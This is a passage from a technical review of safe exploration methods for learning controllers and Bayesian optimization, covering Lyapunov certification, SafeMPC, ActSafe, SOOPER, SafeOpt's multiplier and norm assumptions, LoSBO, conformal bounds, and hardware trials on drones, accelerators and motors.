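Here μ is the predicted next state, σ its posterior standard deviation, and Λ a limit on how steeply v can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues check this condition on a grid of states and add a margin for the gaps between grid points. The certified region is the largest set v ≤ c in which every grid point passes.

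In one dimension, with the goal at 0 and v(x) = x², every next state within βσ of the model's prediction must be closer to 0 than x is. Suppose the model predicts a next state of 0.8x. At x = 1, with βσ = 0.1, the worst case is 0.9, so the point passes. At x = 2, where there is less data and βσ is 0.5, the worst case is 2.1, so the point fails and the certified region must stop short of it. If new data reduces βσ there to 0.3, the worst case is 1.9 and the region can grow. The test is almost impossible to pass very close to the goal. At x = 0.1, for example, even βσ = 0.1 allows a next state of 0.18. This is one reason the method needs an initial policy already known to work near the goal.

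To collect data, the algorithm considers only actions that the bounds guarantee will leave the system inside the certified region, and tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The current policy can then return the system to the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the region from which the policy returns the real system to the goal.

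Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. They supplied a physical model with too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the GP modeled only the dynamics. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than at the start and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. They fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. They note that with this choice the condition holds with high probability for each state separately, whereas the theorem requires it to hold for all states together.

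The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 points, and the twelve variables that describe a drone's motion would need 10²⁴. The theory of exploration also assumes that the algorithm can move the system to any certified state it selects for measurement. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe this as relying on a manual reset at every time step.

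### Predicting several steps ahead

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several actions ahead at every time step, takes the first, observes the new state and plans again. This avoids certifying a whole region in advance. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) combines MPC with a GP model of the dynamics. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, accepts a plan only if the plan ends in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a car, the backup controller might hold it in the center of its lane at low speed.

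After one step, the controller no longer knows the exact state, only a region that contains it. The next prediction has to hold for every state in that region, so the next region is usually larger. SafeMPC encloses each region in an ellipsoid. With a single state variable the ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width w changes as follows:

next w = |a| w + L w + βσ + ½ M w²

The known model multiplies a small deviation by the factor a in one step. L limits how steeply the unknown part of the dynamics can change, which is needed because the algorithm evaluates the GP only at the center of the interval. The third term is the GP's confidence bound. The last term covers the error from approximating a curved model with a straight line, where M limits the curvature.

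For an unstable system with a = 1.2, L = 0.1, βσ = 0.05, no curvature and an exactly known starting state, the half-width w grows to 1.3w + 0.05 at each step.

The controller can slow this growth by including feedback in its plan. Suppose the control input adds directly to the state, and the plan is to push back by 0.8 for every unit the state lies off center. This cuts the stretching from 1.2 to 0.4 but raises the L term from 0.10 to about 0.13, because the input now varies with the state. The new rule is roughly 0.53w + 0.05.

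| Steps ahead | Half-width without feedback | Half-width with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.102 |

The half-width reaches 2.13 after ten steps without feedback but levels off near 0.106 with it. If the backup region extends 0.25 on each side of its center, a plan without feedback can be at most three steps long. More data also help, because halving βσ halves every number in the table.

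The failure probability doesn't grow with the number of steps. The GP's confidence bound covers all states and actions at once, so if it holds, it holds along the whole predicted path. Koller and colleagues contrast this with earlier GP controllers, which predicted uncertainty only approximately and had no theoretical safety guarantee.

Suppose SafeMPC has accepted a five-step plan and taken the first action. If it can't find an acceptable new plan from its current state, it carries out the remaining four actions of the old one and then switches to the backup controller. Because it always has either a new certified plan or the rest of an old one, a system that starts in the backup region stays safe for as long as it runs, with probability at least 1 − δ.

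Koller and colleagues tried plans of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum, starting from 25 readings taken inside the backup region. They scored each length by how much information the readings gave about the dynamics. One-step plans soon stopped being informative, because the pendulum could never go more than one step outside the backup region. Four steps worked best. At five steps, the uncertainty about the final state was so large that few plans qualified, especially early on, when the GP had little data. Koller and colleagues suggest varying the plan length during operation.

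A safe return plan is often too short to perform the task well, so SafeMPC can make a second, longer plan that shares its first action with the safe one and uses any model the engineer chooses. The proof still holds because the controller can always fall back on the return plan. Adding the second plan increased the information gained at every length except one step. β was 2 throughout, as in the Lyapunov experiment. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to an RL task with safety constraints on a cart-pole, a pole hinged to a moving cart.

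### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

SafeMPC solves a difficult optimization problem at every time step, so running it in real time takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't guarantee that the system ever finds a good policy. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to stay safe and find a near-optimal policy, on problems as large as steering a robot from camera images.

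ActSafe learns a model of the dynamics and treats every function within β standard deviations of the model's prediction as plausible. In the practical version, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within a budget under the worst plausible dynamics. ActSafe first runs the safe policies that visit the states where the model is most uncertain, which improves the model and lets more policies count as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward.

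Limiting the expected cost per episode is a weaker definition of safety than SafeMDP's, which requires every visited state to be safe. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten is within the limit.

The theorem assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics and that the user can supply some initial safe policies. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs stays within the safety budget, and after enough episodes ActSafe finds a policy close to the best it could safely reach. The required number of episodes in the theorem grows at least as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. As with SafeOpt, the guarantee of eventually finding a near-optimal policy is mostly of theoretical interest.

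In experiments by As and colleagues, ActSafe with a GP trained on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole for ten episodes each and incurred no safety cost during learning. A version that used only the GP's mean prediction was unsafe, so safety depended on accounting for the GP's uncertainty. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than the unsafe methods.

GPs are hard to scale to camera images and millions of data points, so for these tasks As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same problem and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty. A randomly initialized network can't predict which actions are dangerous, so they also allowed 200,000 practice steps, less than 5 percent of all the data, in which violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than competing methods, but it exceeded the limit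 once in a harder navigation task. As and colleagues say that one can "heuristically apply" the ideas behind the theorem to large problems, which accurately describes this experiment.

Later work has concentrated on having a safe fallback. Wendl and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Prajapat and colleagues that uses MPC to ensure the agent can always return to a safe state. Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy trained beforehand on existing data or in a simulator. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the action goes ahead when the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy takes over when the estimate is 5.

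The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty at every predicted step. The theorem multiplies the uncertainty by 11,880 when there are four state variables, β = 4, noise of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1 percent less than the one before), and costs and kernel values of at most 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 12 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. Applied literally, the formula would require an extremely accurate model before SOOPER did anything except follow the cautious policy.

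SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The exploring policy is then credited with only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn, so it learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues also bound the total reward lost during learning, which ActSafe's theorem does not. They report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods on simulated benchmarks, and they also ran it on hardware. The experiments again used neural networks instead of GPs.

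### Which guarantee survives

The safety proofs for the Lyapunov method, SafeMPC, ActSafe and SOOPER all have two parts. One shows that the system stays safe if the confidence bounds contain the true dynamics at every state and action in every round. The other shows that this condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first part works for any model that supplies bounds, as Berkenkamp and colleagues state explicitly, so it still applies when a neural network supplies them instead of a Gaussian process. Similarly, the safety theorem for SOOPER lists correct bounds as one of its assumptions.

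The second part is a theorem about GPs, and neither ActSafe nor SOOPER provides an equivalent for neural networks. Both papers suggest recalibrating the model on data. This can correct coverage on average, but the proofs require correct coverage everywhere, including the regions with little data that an exploring agent deliberately visits.

So with a neural model, SOOPER is guaranteed to be safe only if the network's bounds happen to be correct. ActSafe's ensemble doesn't satisfy even this condition as written, because its set of plausible dynamics contains only the networks in the ensemble, and the true dynamics are in that set only if one of the networks is exactly correct. Considering the worst of several networks is a sensible precaution, and the experiments suggest that it reduces violations, but it doesn't guarantee safety with any stated probability.

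The guarantee of finding a good policy in finite time also no longer holds, because it depends on information gain, which is calculated from the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that for general statistical models, it is often unclear whether the confidence intervals shrink fast enough.

The GP experiments don't have the full guarantee either. SafeMDP, the Lyapunov method and SafeMPC all ran with a fixed multiplier β well below the theoretical one. Someone using a GP can at least compute the proper β if they have a limit on the norm. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, propose a method that doesn't need this limit. It draws many random functions that agree with the data and uses their highest and lowest values at each input as the bounds. The user has to assume instead that the true function comes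 from the same distribution as the random ones. The method can handle sudden jumps, and they suggest using it for MPC, though they have tested it only for tuning controllers.

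## Simulations that break the assumptions

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true function, hides it from the algorithm, and afterwards compares it with the confidence bound at every input. If a real robot completes fifty trials undamaged, we know that those fifty settings were safe, but not whether the bound held at untried settings, where the true function is still unknown.

Simulations are also easy to repeat. If a method makes an unsafe trial in one run out of twenty, a set of ten robot runs will still include no unsafe trials 60 percent of the time. Ten thousand simulated runs, each with fresh noise, measure the same rate to within about half a percentage point. The experimenter can also enter one wrong value on purpose and keep everything else correct, to see the effect of that mistake alone.

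### How often a fixed multiplier fails

People who implement SafeOpt have mostly replaced the theorem's β with a constant between 2 and 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2. They generated 100 random functions from a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function they created 10,000 data sets of 100 readings at random inputs, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise level, so only the multiplier differed from the theorem's, and checked on a fine grid whether the band μ(x) ± 2σ(x) contained the whole function.

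On average, the band missed the function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450, which would occur if the band missed each function either every time or never. So for most functions, the band must have either almost always contained the function or almost always missed it somewhere. Repeating the experiment with new noise rarely changes the outcome, because it depends mostly on which function the user has.

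The two versions of the paper describe the test differently. In the first, Fiedler and colleagues check the band on an interval four times as wide as the one the data came from, which is a much harsher test. In the journal version, they give the same interval for the data and the check.

The computable β always exceeds the norm, which is 10 here, so a multiplier of 2 is too small. In the earlier one-observation example (lengthscale 1, the value 1 at input 0, a safety threshold of 0), the GP with β = 2 certifies inputs out to 0.46 as safe. But a function with norm 10 can equal 1 at input 0 and fall to zero by input 0.1.

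### From a failed bound to an unsafe trial

A failed bound doesn't always cause harm. The function may leave the band only where the algorithm never samples, or it may rise above the band, where it is safer than predicted. To count unsafe trials, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 functions with norm 10, for 20 trials per run and 10,000 runs per function. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that every function had safe and unsafe regions, and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10 percent above the function's steepest slope.

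The table gives the results. A run counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe trial. Final performance measures how far the recommended input gets from the safety threshold toward the true maximum. The three rows with a computed β use a failure probability δ of 0.01. The last row shows the replacement algorithm, LoSBO.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
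|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, computed β, norm entered as 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, computed β, norm entered as 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, computed β, norm entered as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Fiedler and colleagues stress that 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with β = 2, but this was for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average was about 4 percent. Reporting the worst case is fair, because the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ for every function within the norm limit, and users can't know beforehand whether theirs is one of the bad ones.

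With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the guarantee allowed up to 10,000. The computed β is therefore still conservative, at least for these functions.

With the norm understated as 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, more than thirteen times the permitted rate of 1 percent. The average rate over all the functions was only 0.859 percent, so an engineer who validated this setting on random test functions and looked only at the average would have approved it.

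Fiedler and colleagues also tested a GP whose lengthscale was four times too long, on functions generated with a Matérn kernel. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. These numbers can't both be right, since the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above 1 percent. A lengthscale five times too short hurt performance more. Using a squared-exponential kernel for Matérn functions barely affected performance as long as the lengthscale was correct.

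It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a robot. All the functions have one input, and the failure rates depend partly on how the experimenters generate them. Fiedler and colleagues used two methods, and the functions from one of them look bumpier and seem harder for the bounds to contain. The experiments show that a fixed β can fail often even when the kernel, the noise level and the Lipschitz constant are all correct, but they can't be used to predict how often it will fail on a particular machine.

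### A generous norm stalls the search

Entering a large norm to avoid the danger of too small a one makes SafeOpt fail to start more often. As the table shows, it failed to start in 30 percent of runs even with the correct norm, and in 68 percent when the norm was doubled.

Most of this is due to the noise level. One reading with noise 0.1 leaves σ at about 0.1, so the lower bound is more than one unit below the prediction when β is well above 10, and more than two units below when β is well above 20. The value at the starting point therefore has to be far above the threshold before the algorithm can certify any neighbor. The algorithm can reduce σ by measuring the same input again, but it had only 20 trials in these experiments.

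A user also cannot tell which values are generous. Under the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, a smooth bump of height 1 has norm 1. A ripple that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at five points half a unit apart is no taller than the noise in the earlier example, but any function that contains it has a norm of at least 3.5. If the points are a quarter of a unit apart, the norm is at least 43. Few engineers could rule out a ripple of that size in the performance of a real machine.

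The norm has several exact mathematical descriptions. For many kernels it is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with larger weights on faster oscillations, so a quick ripple adds a lot to the norm. Fiedler and colleagues examined these descriptions and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit on the norm. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody can derive such a limit in any nontrivial case. Most other kernel methods avoid this problem because they need the norm only in their analysis, but safe exploration needs it as an input to the program before the first trial.

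### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant L but drops the norm limit. The user also supplies a number E that the measurement error never exceeds in either direction. After reading the value y at input x, LoSBO certifies every input x′ for which

y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes two steps. The true value at x is at least y − E, because noise can't have raised the reading by more than E. On the way from x to x′ the function can fall by at most L times the distance, so its value at x′ is at least h. The starting inputs are safe by assumption and every added input is safe by this argument, so LoSBO never makes an unsafe trial. There is no failure probability, because nothing in the proof is random.

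In the one-observation example, suppose the error is at most 0.3. The reading of 1 at input 0 then certifies inputs out to 0.7 if the Lipschitz constant L is 1, and out to 0.14 if L is 5. The GP rule without a Lipschitz constant certified inputs out to 0.46 with β = 2 and 0.22 with β = 4.

The algorithm still uses the GP to choose which certified input to try next. Since β no longer affects safety, the user can tune it freely, even during a run, and can also refit the lengthscale. Fiedler and colleagues kept β at 2, which is far too optimistic for functions with norm 10, but here the optimism only makes the algorithm explore more aggressively inside a region that is already safe. They think this is why LoSBO outperformed SafeOpt even when SafeOpt had the correct kernel, norm and noise level.

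In the experiments, E is twice the true noise limit. Near the edge of the safe region, noise alone can push a safe input's reading below the threshold, which might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine. Doubling E keeps the algorithm far enough from the edge to prevent these false alarms.

The change has drawbacks. LoSBO doesn't average repeated readings as a GP does. It subtracts the full noise bound E from each one separately, so repeating a measurement helps only if a new reading is higher than the earlier ones. SafeOpt's theorem about eventually finding the best reachable input also doesn't carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some functions, although they didn't encounter any.

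Like SafeOpt, LoSBO works on a grid of candidate inputs, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. LoSBO's safe set is always a union of balls around measured inputs, so the variant searches each ball with an ordinary optimizer and picks the best result. In one dimension, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a computed β. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten dimensions, comparing it only with random search.

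LoSBO's zero unsafe runs in the table follow from its proof, because the algorithm received a Lipschitz constant 10 percent above the value calculated from the true function. SafeOpt also had zero unsafe runs when it received the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a quarter of the true norm, but they didn't run LoSBO with a quarter of the true Lipschitz constant.

### Whether anyone knows the slope

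The case for LoSBO therefore depends on whether users can supply L more reliably than B. The slope has a plain meaning and doesn't depend on the choice of kernel. It is also less sensitive to small details. When the points of the ripple of height 0.1 move from half a unit apart to a quarter, the lower limit on the slope doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, while the lower limit on the norm rises about twelvefold.

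Control engineers have worked with Lipschitz constants and noise limits for decades. In a short paper for that audience, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest taking the Lipschitz constant L from physical knowledge of the system or from a high-fidelity simulator. They add that practitioners have to judge the Lipschitz assumption case by case. A user who takes L from a simulator assumes that the real machine is nowhere more sensitive than the simulated one.

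The steepest slope measured so far is only a lower limit on the function's true steepest slope, because a steeper stretch could lie between measurements or beyond them. Methods for estimating Lipschitz constants exist, but Fiedler and colleagues reject them for this purpose because they require measurements of the function, each of which would already have to be safe.

Tuning a controller can be an especially bad case. Suppose a controller multiplies the system's deviation from its target by a factor a at every step, and an engineer scores it by the sum of the squared deviations. Starting from a deviation of 1, the score is 1/(1 − a²). Its slope is 1.8 at a = 0.5 and about 50 at a = 0.9, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1, where the system becomes unstable. An engineer who estimated L at a = 0.5 would be wrong by a factor of 28 at a = 0.9. No finite L is valid all the way to the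 stability boundary, which is what the algorithm is supposed to detect. The engineer can cap the score or use a safety measure that grows less sharply, but then the guarantee depends on choosing that measure well.

A Lipschitz constant L also has to hold everywhere, so one steep region makes the algorithm cautious in all the flat ones. Fiedler and colleagues accept that setting L too high slows exploration, just as setting the norm too high does. They consider this unavoidable for any method that needs a number from the user in advance. They argue only that engineers can discuss a slope sensibly, whereas they have to guess the norm. That seems right, so L is a better assumption than the norm, though still not a safe one.

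### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it. A finite set of readings can give only a lower limit, because a narrow spike between two of them could make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any reading. An upper limit requires an assumption about how the function behaves where no readings were taken.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, make that assumption explicit. They start from the smallest-norm function that passes through all the measured points. Its norm is easy to compute and never exceeds the true norm. As the points become denser, the computed norm rises toward the true norm, but the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

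For kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, the gap closes at a predictable pace. If the true function is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, the norm of the difference between it and the fitted function shrinks at least as fast as a power of g, the largest gap between measured points. Wenzel and colleagues therefore measure the function on several grids of increasing density, fit the curve

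(norm of the fitted function)² ≈ c − b · gᵖ

to the results, and read off the value at g = 0. The estimate of the true norm is √c. A second version adds up how much the fitted function changes from each grid to the next, and extrapolates the sum to get an upper limit.

The estimates are very accurate on functions with known norms. For the sine wave sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, the true norm is 4.50 with the roughest of three Matérn kernels, 21.19 with the next and 64.69 with the smoothest. The method gave 4.50, 21.19 and 64.73. The large differences between kernels for one simple wave also show how hard the norm is to guess. Wenzel and colleagues say that the second version always gave a valid upper limit, but their results include one exception, a value of 4.49873 for the roughest kernel, just below the true 4.49880. The error is negligible in practice, but it shows that the output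 is an estimate and not a proven bound. Wenzel and colleagues also acknowledge that applying the theory to finitely many points is partly heuristic.

The method needs a lot of data. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two, all without noise and from functions that were safe to evaluate anywhere. Some problems meet these conditions. Their example is a model predictive controller for a chemical reactor. The controller is a program that engineers can run offline as often as they like. It solves a difficult optimization at every time step, so they want to replace it with a quick approximation and need to know the largest possible error. The method estimated the controller's norm at about 46, and the resulting error bound held at every point of a 100-by-100 grid.

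A system exploring safely, by contrast, has perhaps fifty noisy readings, all from the region it has already certified. It can't sample a dense grid over the whole range without testing dangerous settings. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy and restricted measurements to future work. For now, a user could apply their estimator to a simulator to get the norm of its performance function, but would have to trust that the real function's norm is no larger.

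Two earlier algorithms estimate the norm during safe exploration: PACSBO (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) and its successor in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025). Wenzel and colleagues note that both treat the target function as random. The guarantee therefore covers most functions from some distribution, and the user's own function may be among the exceptions. The experiment with β = 2 shows why this matters, because the band failed repeatedly on the same functions.

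### Bounds from sampled scenarios

The two sampled-scenario methods described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, rely on a fact about random draws. If a program draws N values from a distribution and then one more, the last value is the largest with probability 1/(N + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. After 999 draws, the chance that the next one exceeds them all is one in a thousand. The initial draws might still be unusually low, and more sampling guards against that too. With 459 draws, one can be 99 percent sure that the largest exceeds at least 99 percent of all future values.

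The 2025 method by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann samples the measurement noise, which is reasonable when engineers have a good model of the noise or a set of recorded errors. But the method still needs a limit on the norm, which is harder to establish.

The 2026 method by Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues avoids the norm by taking its bounds from randomly sampled functions. It relies on the true function behaving like a typical draw, and measurements can't confirm this in regions where none have been taken. The program can always draw more functions, but if they are all smoother than the true one, more draws will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong bounds. As with a GP prior, the user's knowledge enters through the choice of distribution. An engineer may find it easier to recognize implausible sampled functions than to pick a value for B.

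### Controlling the rate of violations

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is cautious but does not enforce a hard limit. Caution is enough for many tasks. If a crash delays a robotics lab by an afternoon but damages no equipment, the lab may accept a few crashes to learn faster, and a method could aim to limit their number.

Conformal prediction gives a model's intervals a chosen coverage rate without assuming the model is correct. In its basic form, the user sets aside some data, say 99 examples, and divides each prediction's error by the model's standard deviation for that prediction. The 95th smallest of these scaled errors becomes the multiplier for the standard deviation in future intervals. If the next example comes from the same source as the 99, its scaled error is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, so the interval contains it with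 probability at least 95 percent. This holds even if the kernel is badly wrong, though the intervals may then be very wide. The guarantee depends on the new example coming from the same source, and an exploring system violates that condition by deliberately picking inputs unlike those it has already measured.

Online conformal prediction drops this condition and adjusts the intervals after every result. A simple version raises the multiplier by η(1 − α) after each miss and lowers it by ηα after each hit, where α is the target miss rate and η the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, a miss adds 0.45 and a hit removes 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss. Over T rounds, the multiplier's total change is η times the number of misses minus αT, that is, η(misses − αT). The multiplier can't drift far, because very wide intervals stop missing and very narrow ones miss all the time. This keeps the difference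 bounded, so the fraction of misses approaches α. The argument doesn't depend on a kernel, a norm or a slope, and it holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary selects.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) combines this idea with a SafeOpt-style search in an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP. The user chooses the largest acceptable fraction of unsafe trials and supplies at least one input known to be safe. If the safety readings have no noise, the fraction of unsafe trials over the whole run stays within the limit. If the readings are noisy, it stays within the limit with a probability the user sets, and the algorithm becomes more cautious to allow for mistaken feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove both guarantees for any safety function, but the limit must be above zero.

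A guarantee that assumes nothing about the function can't be very strong. Suppose the limit on unsafe trials is 10 percent, the run has 50 trials and the readings are exact. An algorithm with no model could meet the same limit by trying settings at random until five were unsafe, then using the known safe input for the remaining trials. The guarantee alone is therefore no reason to prefer SAFE-BOCP. The method's value depends on how much its search achieves within that limit, which only experiments can show. Zhang and colleagues report favorable results on synthetic and real data.

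The guarantee also limits only how often violations occur, not how severe they are, and it doesn't ensure that any particular trial is safe. If its assumptions hold and δ = 0.05, a SafeOpt run has at least a 95 percent chance of containing no unsafe trials. SAFE-BOCP with a limit of 5 percent allows two unsafe trials in every run of 50. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company testing candidate drugs on patients to find an effective one while limiting how many cause side effects. A limit on the fraction of unsafe trials suits that problem if the side effects are mild, but it is no use for a drone that would be destroyed by its first crash.

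## Trials on robots, vehicles and accelerators

Hardware trials test a bound on real functions, whereas simulations can measure how often it fails only on invented ones. The trials take time and money, and few exist. Stenger and colleagues count 16 papers with safe exploration among the 110 in their review. Another 57 used Bayesian optimization without extensions. In these, a failed trial presumably did little harm, or the engineers had set a search range narrow enough to avoid one.

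Stenger and colleagues searched for "Bayesian optimization" in the titles and abstracts of leading robotics and control journals and conferences. They kept papers published by 2025 in which every query ran a controller on a physical machine, and added some from other venues without claiming to have found them all. These criteria exclude simulations, tuning on recorded data, and robots that use a GP to map their surroundings or plan a path. They also exclude control with a learned GP model of the dynamics, unless the controller's parameters are also tuned by Bayesian optimization on the physical machine. Because the search covers only published papers, it misses any campaign that went unreported because it went badly.

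By the review's categories, six of the 16 safe-exploration papers used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones, and five used industrial or scientific machines. The other five used legged robots (two papers), a race car, a soft gripper and a hockey-playing robot. The great majority of the 110 papers tuned fewer than ten parameters.

### A drone with two gains

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause describe their experiment in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* as the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. They tuned the position-error and velocity gains that control a small commercial drone along one horizontal axis. In each trial the drone had to move one meter, and a program scored five seconds of flight on tracking error and control effort.

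The program chose from a grid of 10,000 pairs of gains, which deliberately included positive gains that are certain to crash the drone. It started from a stable pair that flew poorly. The GP had a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains and β = 2. The search range for each gain was 0.7 wide, or fourteen lengthscales. Two settings that differ by 0.1 in one gain have a correlation of only 0.14, so the program could certify only settings close to those it had already flown.

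After 30 flights, the program had found much better gains. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause report that it never tried a setting below the safety threshold. They note that an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with both gains at 0.1, which makes the drone unstable.

The safety threshold was within 5 percent of the starting controller's score, so a small violation would have made the drone fly clumsily rather than crash. But the GP's noise was set to 10 percent of that score, so a single measurement couldn't reliably detect a small violation.

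### Two accelerators

Operators of SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, adjust hundreds of parameters, far too many for SafeOpt's grid of candidates. The method in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) draws a line through the current best setting, runs SafeOpt along it, and repeats with a new line. Experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters for the trials. The safe version kept to its constraint, which also sped up the search by shrinking the region to be searched. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the laser's pulse energy was higher than at the operators' previous setting.

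The constraint was a minimum pulse energy, and falling below it is a nuisance for the scientists using the beam. The monitors that detect stray electrons, which can damage equipment, were out of use for technical reasons. The trial therefore showed that the method can keep pulse energy above a minimum on a large machine, but did not test whether it can prevent equipment damage. Because machine time was limited, the comparison included only two runs of the line method without safety constraints and two of a standard optimizer, and the result with 40 parameters comes from a single run.

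Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, returned to SwissFEL and added a proton accelerator at the same institute, with a beam of about 1.3 megawatts. They tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints and call the results promising. On the proton accelerator, if a single loss monitor exceeds its limit, the safety system stops the beam and operating time is lost. This system didn't depend on the GP, so it gave the machine a second layer of protection.

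Several of their changes deal with problems that SafeOpt's theorem does not cover. The GP predicts the average loss at a setting, but the safety system reacts to individual readings, so they allow an extra margin for noise. They also limit each move to a tenth of the parameter range, because the accelerator's feedback systems may not keep up with an abrupt change, even when the settings before and after are both safe.

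Operators also see live plots of the predicted safe set and can adjust the lengthscale if the set looks wrong. Kirschner and colleagues use a made-up function to show why this may be necessary. Lengthscales of 0.1 and 0.2 work, but with 0.5 the GP predicts the wrong safe set after its first reading, and an unsafe trial follows. An experienced operator may well catch such a mistake, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds if the kernel changes during a run.

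Having 224 constraints also makes β harder to choose, because a value that is adequate for one constraint may be too small for hundreds. A normal variable lies more than two standard deviations above its mean about 2.3 percent of the time. If 224 independent losses were all predicted to be exactly two standard deviations below their limits, at least one would exceed its limit in 99 percent of trials. The real risk is much lower, because most monitors will be far from their limits at any given moment.

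### Motors, legs and a race car

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tuned six gains across three controllers on an electric motor. Each test takes several minutes, whereas an accelerator can run hundreds in a quarter of an hour. At three minutes per test, the 600 steps on SwissFEL would have taken 30 hours and worn the motor. The team built their kernel as a sum of terms that each depend on only some of the gains, which lets the GP learn from fewer tests. They report that the method tuned the motor more efficiently than earlier safe algorithms while keeping it safe.

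König and colleagues wrote three of the 16 papers, all on motion systems: a rotational drive in 2021, a precision positioning system in 2023 and equipment for the semiconductor industry in 2025. The 2025 work also allows for a machine that changes over time, which standard SafeOpt does not. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, simulated a drifting system and found that SafeOpt kept treating its starting setting as safe after the drift had made it unsafe. Their own algorithm subtracts a margin for the fastest change the user thinks possible, so its safe set can shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty.

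Widmer and colleagues (2023) tuned both the gait and the feedback parameters of a legged robot in the real world, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). Stenger and colleagues class this work as both contextual and safe. The program learns how the best parameters depend on the operating conditions, and it certifies settings only for the current conditions.

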